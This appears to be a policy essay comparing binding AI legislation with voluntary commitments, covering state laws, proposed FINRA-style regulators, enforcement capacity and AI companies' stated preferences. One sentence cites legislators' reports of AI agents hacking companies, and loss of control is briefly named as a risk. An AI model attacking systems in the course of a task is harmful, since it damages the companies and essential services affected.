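1. Rules must bind developers that would refuse to sign.
2. They must outlast the managers and governments that made them.
3. Their terms should be public and the same for everyone.
4. The state can enforce them.

*Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left American think tank Third Way, accepts that most developers are responsible and cooperative but still calls for compulsory vetting and a ban on releasing any model that fails. These positions are consistent, because one uncooperative developer could do serious damage. The legislators behind three state laws make a related case in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They call recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot, and write that essential systems are at risk if researchers can't reliably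 prevent such attacks.

Signing doesn't necessarily bind a company to much. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Joint Commitment leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, is more hopeful about the Joint Commitment. It argues that self-regulation could work, but only with binding enforcement or federal oversight.

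The usual reply is that companies can leave. This is a serious problem for a small state acting alone, but a developer is unlikely to give up the American or European market to avoid a testing rule. Foreign developers that give their models away are harder to deal with. Fortune pointed out that the American framework seems to omit the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most. Congress could pass a law covering them, but the government could enforce it mainly against the American websites and cloud services that distribute them.

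Londoño hopes that a framework from Congress would outlast changes of administration, but the record is mixed. Canada repealed its digital services tax, New York cut the fines in its AI law before the law took effect, and the EU postponed part of the AI Act. CAISI's testing agreements, however, continued under a new president, although neither side could enforce them.

A statute holds up better when a company changes its mind. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, but it would need a majority in the state legislature to drop a duty under SB 53. Legislators also have to vote in public to weaken a law, so opponents can object beforehand.

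### Public and equal terms

*The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, a Washington Examiner column, complains that only a handful of large companies would learn the standards in the American framework, leaving their competitors to guess. A fellow's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) adds that the same agencies both set the classified tests and decide which models meet them, so nobody outside can catch their mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, which would deal with much of the problem because they could see secret material without publishing it.

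Londoño (2026) opposes licensing AI models the way the FDA approves drugs, because he expects officials to use that power against companies they dislike. But in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, he argues that the informal system is worse. A formal regulator must at least tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals, and Congress limits its powers. In June 2026, Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the export controls lifted, and outsiders never learned why its models had been considered too dangerous or why they were later considered safe.

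He may be undervaluing speed. The FDA usually takes ten months or more to review a new drug, whereas Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days. A developer that expects to replace its flagship model within months might reasonably prefer the arbitrary system. A smaller company whose chief executive can't reach the Treasury secretary would probably prefer the formal one.

Cato's position is reasonably consistent, though it can look otherwise. Londoño wants few rules, and he wants Congress to write them. In May he warned that rigid rules could stifle AI before people understood its benefits, and in July he asked Congress for a statute. In October he called the Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), and insisted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any federal law must override the states' rules.

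The same rule can burden smaller developers more than larger ones. An outside audit that costs $5 million a year would take about 0.01% of a developer's revenue if it earns $40 billion, but 1% if it earns $500 million. This is one reason to exempt smaller companies, as California and New York do for most duties. In 49 interviews with technology executives and policymakers, Lawfare found that industry leaders wanted clear rules but warned against rigid, uniform ones.

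Negotiating also favors the largest companies, because they have the most time for it. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, observes that the largest firms often lead self-regulation and can come to dominate the discussion. A legislature can at least exempt small companies openly.

Rules become outdated when legislators write technical details into the statute, as California's did, but legislators can instead leave those details to an office with rule-making power, as New York's did.

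### Can the state enforce its own law?

No authority has yet fined a developer under any of the four AI laws. A large part of the worry about enforcement is a lack of staff. The Brennan Center reported in June that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. CISA is one of three agencies that run the classified testing process under Trump's order, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million.

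Critics of legislation often object that agencies lack the capacity to evaluate AI models, but this is a poor reason to prefer negotiating, because an agency would have the same problem under a memorandum. If anything, the shortage favours legislation, because a law can require companies to pay a fee that funds evaluations, whereas a company can stop paying a voluntary fee it dislikes.

A law also has to restrain the government that enforces it. In Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy call for swift legislation to restore public trust. They warn that the law would achieve nothing if the administration could still switch a model off with an export control letter, since officials would ignore the new framework whenever a letter was easier. This is a good point that supporters of a federal law seldom make. A statute that adds duties for developers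 but leaves every informal power in place wouldn't give companies the predictability that is supposed to justify it.

It is less certain that a law would restore trust. The Federation of American Scientists thinks binding law builds public trust because it makes the government an enforcer rather than a partner. But the Federation also cites a Pew survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively. A new law may not do much to reassure people who doubt the government's ability to enforce it.

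### Soft rules that harden into law

The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to treat voluntary rules as a first stage. Officials can write them quickly, find out which parts work, and then make those parts compulsory. The federation compares two American attempts.

In 2013 President Obama ordered the standards agency NIST to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework, which it published in 2014. In 2016 officials reorganised federal agencies' yearly security audits around the framework's five functions, so agencies were already using its terms when a 2017 order gave them 90 days to report on how they were applying it. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their IT budgets. The framework then spread to contractors that wanted government work, and Ohio, Utah and other states gave companies that follow it a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

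In 2012 the Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles. In 2015 it drafted a bill to make them enforceable. Companies said the bill would block innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. The bill found no sponsors in Congress.

The federation attributes the difference to leverage. The government controls its agencies' budgets and can set conditions for its contractors, but it had no such leverage over Facebook or Google as collectors of personal data. Because the government now buys a lot of AI, it could repeat what it did with cybersecurity.

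This explains the two cases well, but the cybersecurity framework never became a law that binds companies in general, and it is still voluntary for most private infrastructure twelve years after NIST published it. Officials can also use purchasing power against safety, and in 2026 the Pentagon used it to try to remove a developer's safety limits. A small state buys little, so it would have even less leverage.

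SB 53 is a better example for AI, because it gave legal force to the kind of safety framework that companies had already promised in Seoul. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that company frameworks, state bills and the EU's AI Act developed together and share core priorities. It warns that the remaining disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often held up legislation.

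Britain is a counterexample. When Haven wrote in September 2024, the new Labour government had signalled that it would introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, Britain has three memoranda but has not passed such a law.

American electric utilities followed voluntary reliability standards for decades. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people, and two years later Congress made such standards compulsory, with an industry body to enforce them under federal supervision. *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, suggests that AI developers' existing commitments and the Frontier Model Forum could grow into a similar body. The precedent is uncomfortable because the grid's standards became compulsory only after a disaster.

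### Laws that leave the detail to others

In the other combined approach, legislators first set the duty and the penalty in a statute, and people who know the technology then work out the detail, as the EU did with its Code of Practice. The American proposals mostly copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by its members and supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them.

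Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Supporters of such a body think it would solve the problem of expertise. A Washington Examiner column, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, argued that member fees could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without yearly appropriations from Congress.

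The history of FINRA suggests that this arrangement is hard to keep stable. According to a Cato Institute article, Congress at first left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. But the exchanges supervised themselves less well than Congress had hoped, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions. More recently, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviews the case.

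Cato's article describes a dilemma. If the government supervises a private regulator loosely, the regulator exercises public power without answering to anyone. If it supervises closely, approvals and appeals bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Its solution is to split the job among several private bodies, which would write tests and audit developers, each under the federal agency that already handles the risk. The cybersecurity body would answer to CISA, for example, and the biological one to the health department. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing. Either only a federal agency could block a release or impose a fine, or a private body's decision to do so would take effect only after prompt agency review. The statute would set deadlines for that review.

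Keeping coercive decisions with the government is sensible, and the deadlines would address much of the complaint about delay. Dividing the work by type of risk is less convincing. Cato's article lists loss of control among the dangers of frontier AI but names no agency to supervise testing for it, and no agency is an obvious choice. The article also relies on expertise at agencies such as CISA, which has been losing that expertise.

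Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power and found that industry-led initiatives can serve an important function in safety. This offers some support for giving industry a role. But in both industries a regulator can already ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, so the finding better supports a statute with industry help than voluntary rules alone.

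### What the companies ask for

The largest developers now mostly ask for some kind of law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of them.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe | Detailed rules to keep assessors independent, including random assignment |
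| OpenAI | CAISI as the main testing body, with no position on whether it could halt a release | Every state law should require them |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly, at first checking whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Part of licensing |
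| Meta | No review before release | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's proposal is three years old and may not reflect what the company wants now. In July, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed on Washington's role.

These requests are useful evidence that the industry isn't united against legislation. They are weaker evidence of what companies would accept in a particular bill, since a company risks little by supporting regulation in general. Anthropic's request is the most credible, because the agency it describes could block Anthropic's own models, and the company had recently lost two models to a government order. But the agency would also hold back less careful rivals, so the request isn't purely selfless.

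Google's plan is much less demanding. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary when he announced the plan (Walker 2026). If auditors only check whether a company followed its own process, a company with a weak process can pass. The Seoul commitments and SB 53 left the same gap.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would see models earlier than the 30-day review allows, which is an advantage. But a model can gain dangerous abilities late in training, and officials would have no say over the finished version. Meta has signed the Joint Commitment, so it has accepted an outside auditor even though Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention one.

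The companies also differ over state laws. Anthropic opposes overriding them unless a federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI describes them as a bridge to a national standard and would leave subjects such as child safety and education to the states. OpenAI's plan for a federal law, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules.

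In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed that plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argued that the plan relies on evaluation methods nobody has developed yet, and that there could be a period with no working rules if Congress overrides state laws first. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal body has staff, published standards and some completed evaluations. A company that still objected would mainly be asking for a period without working rules.
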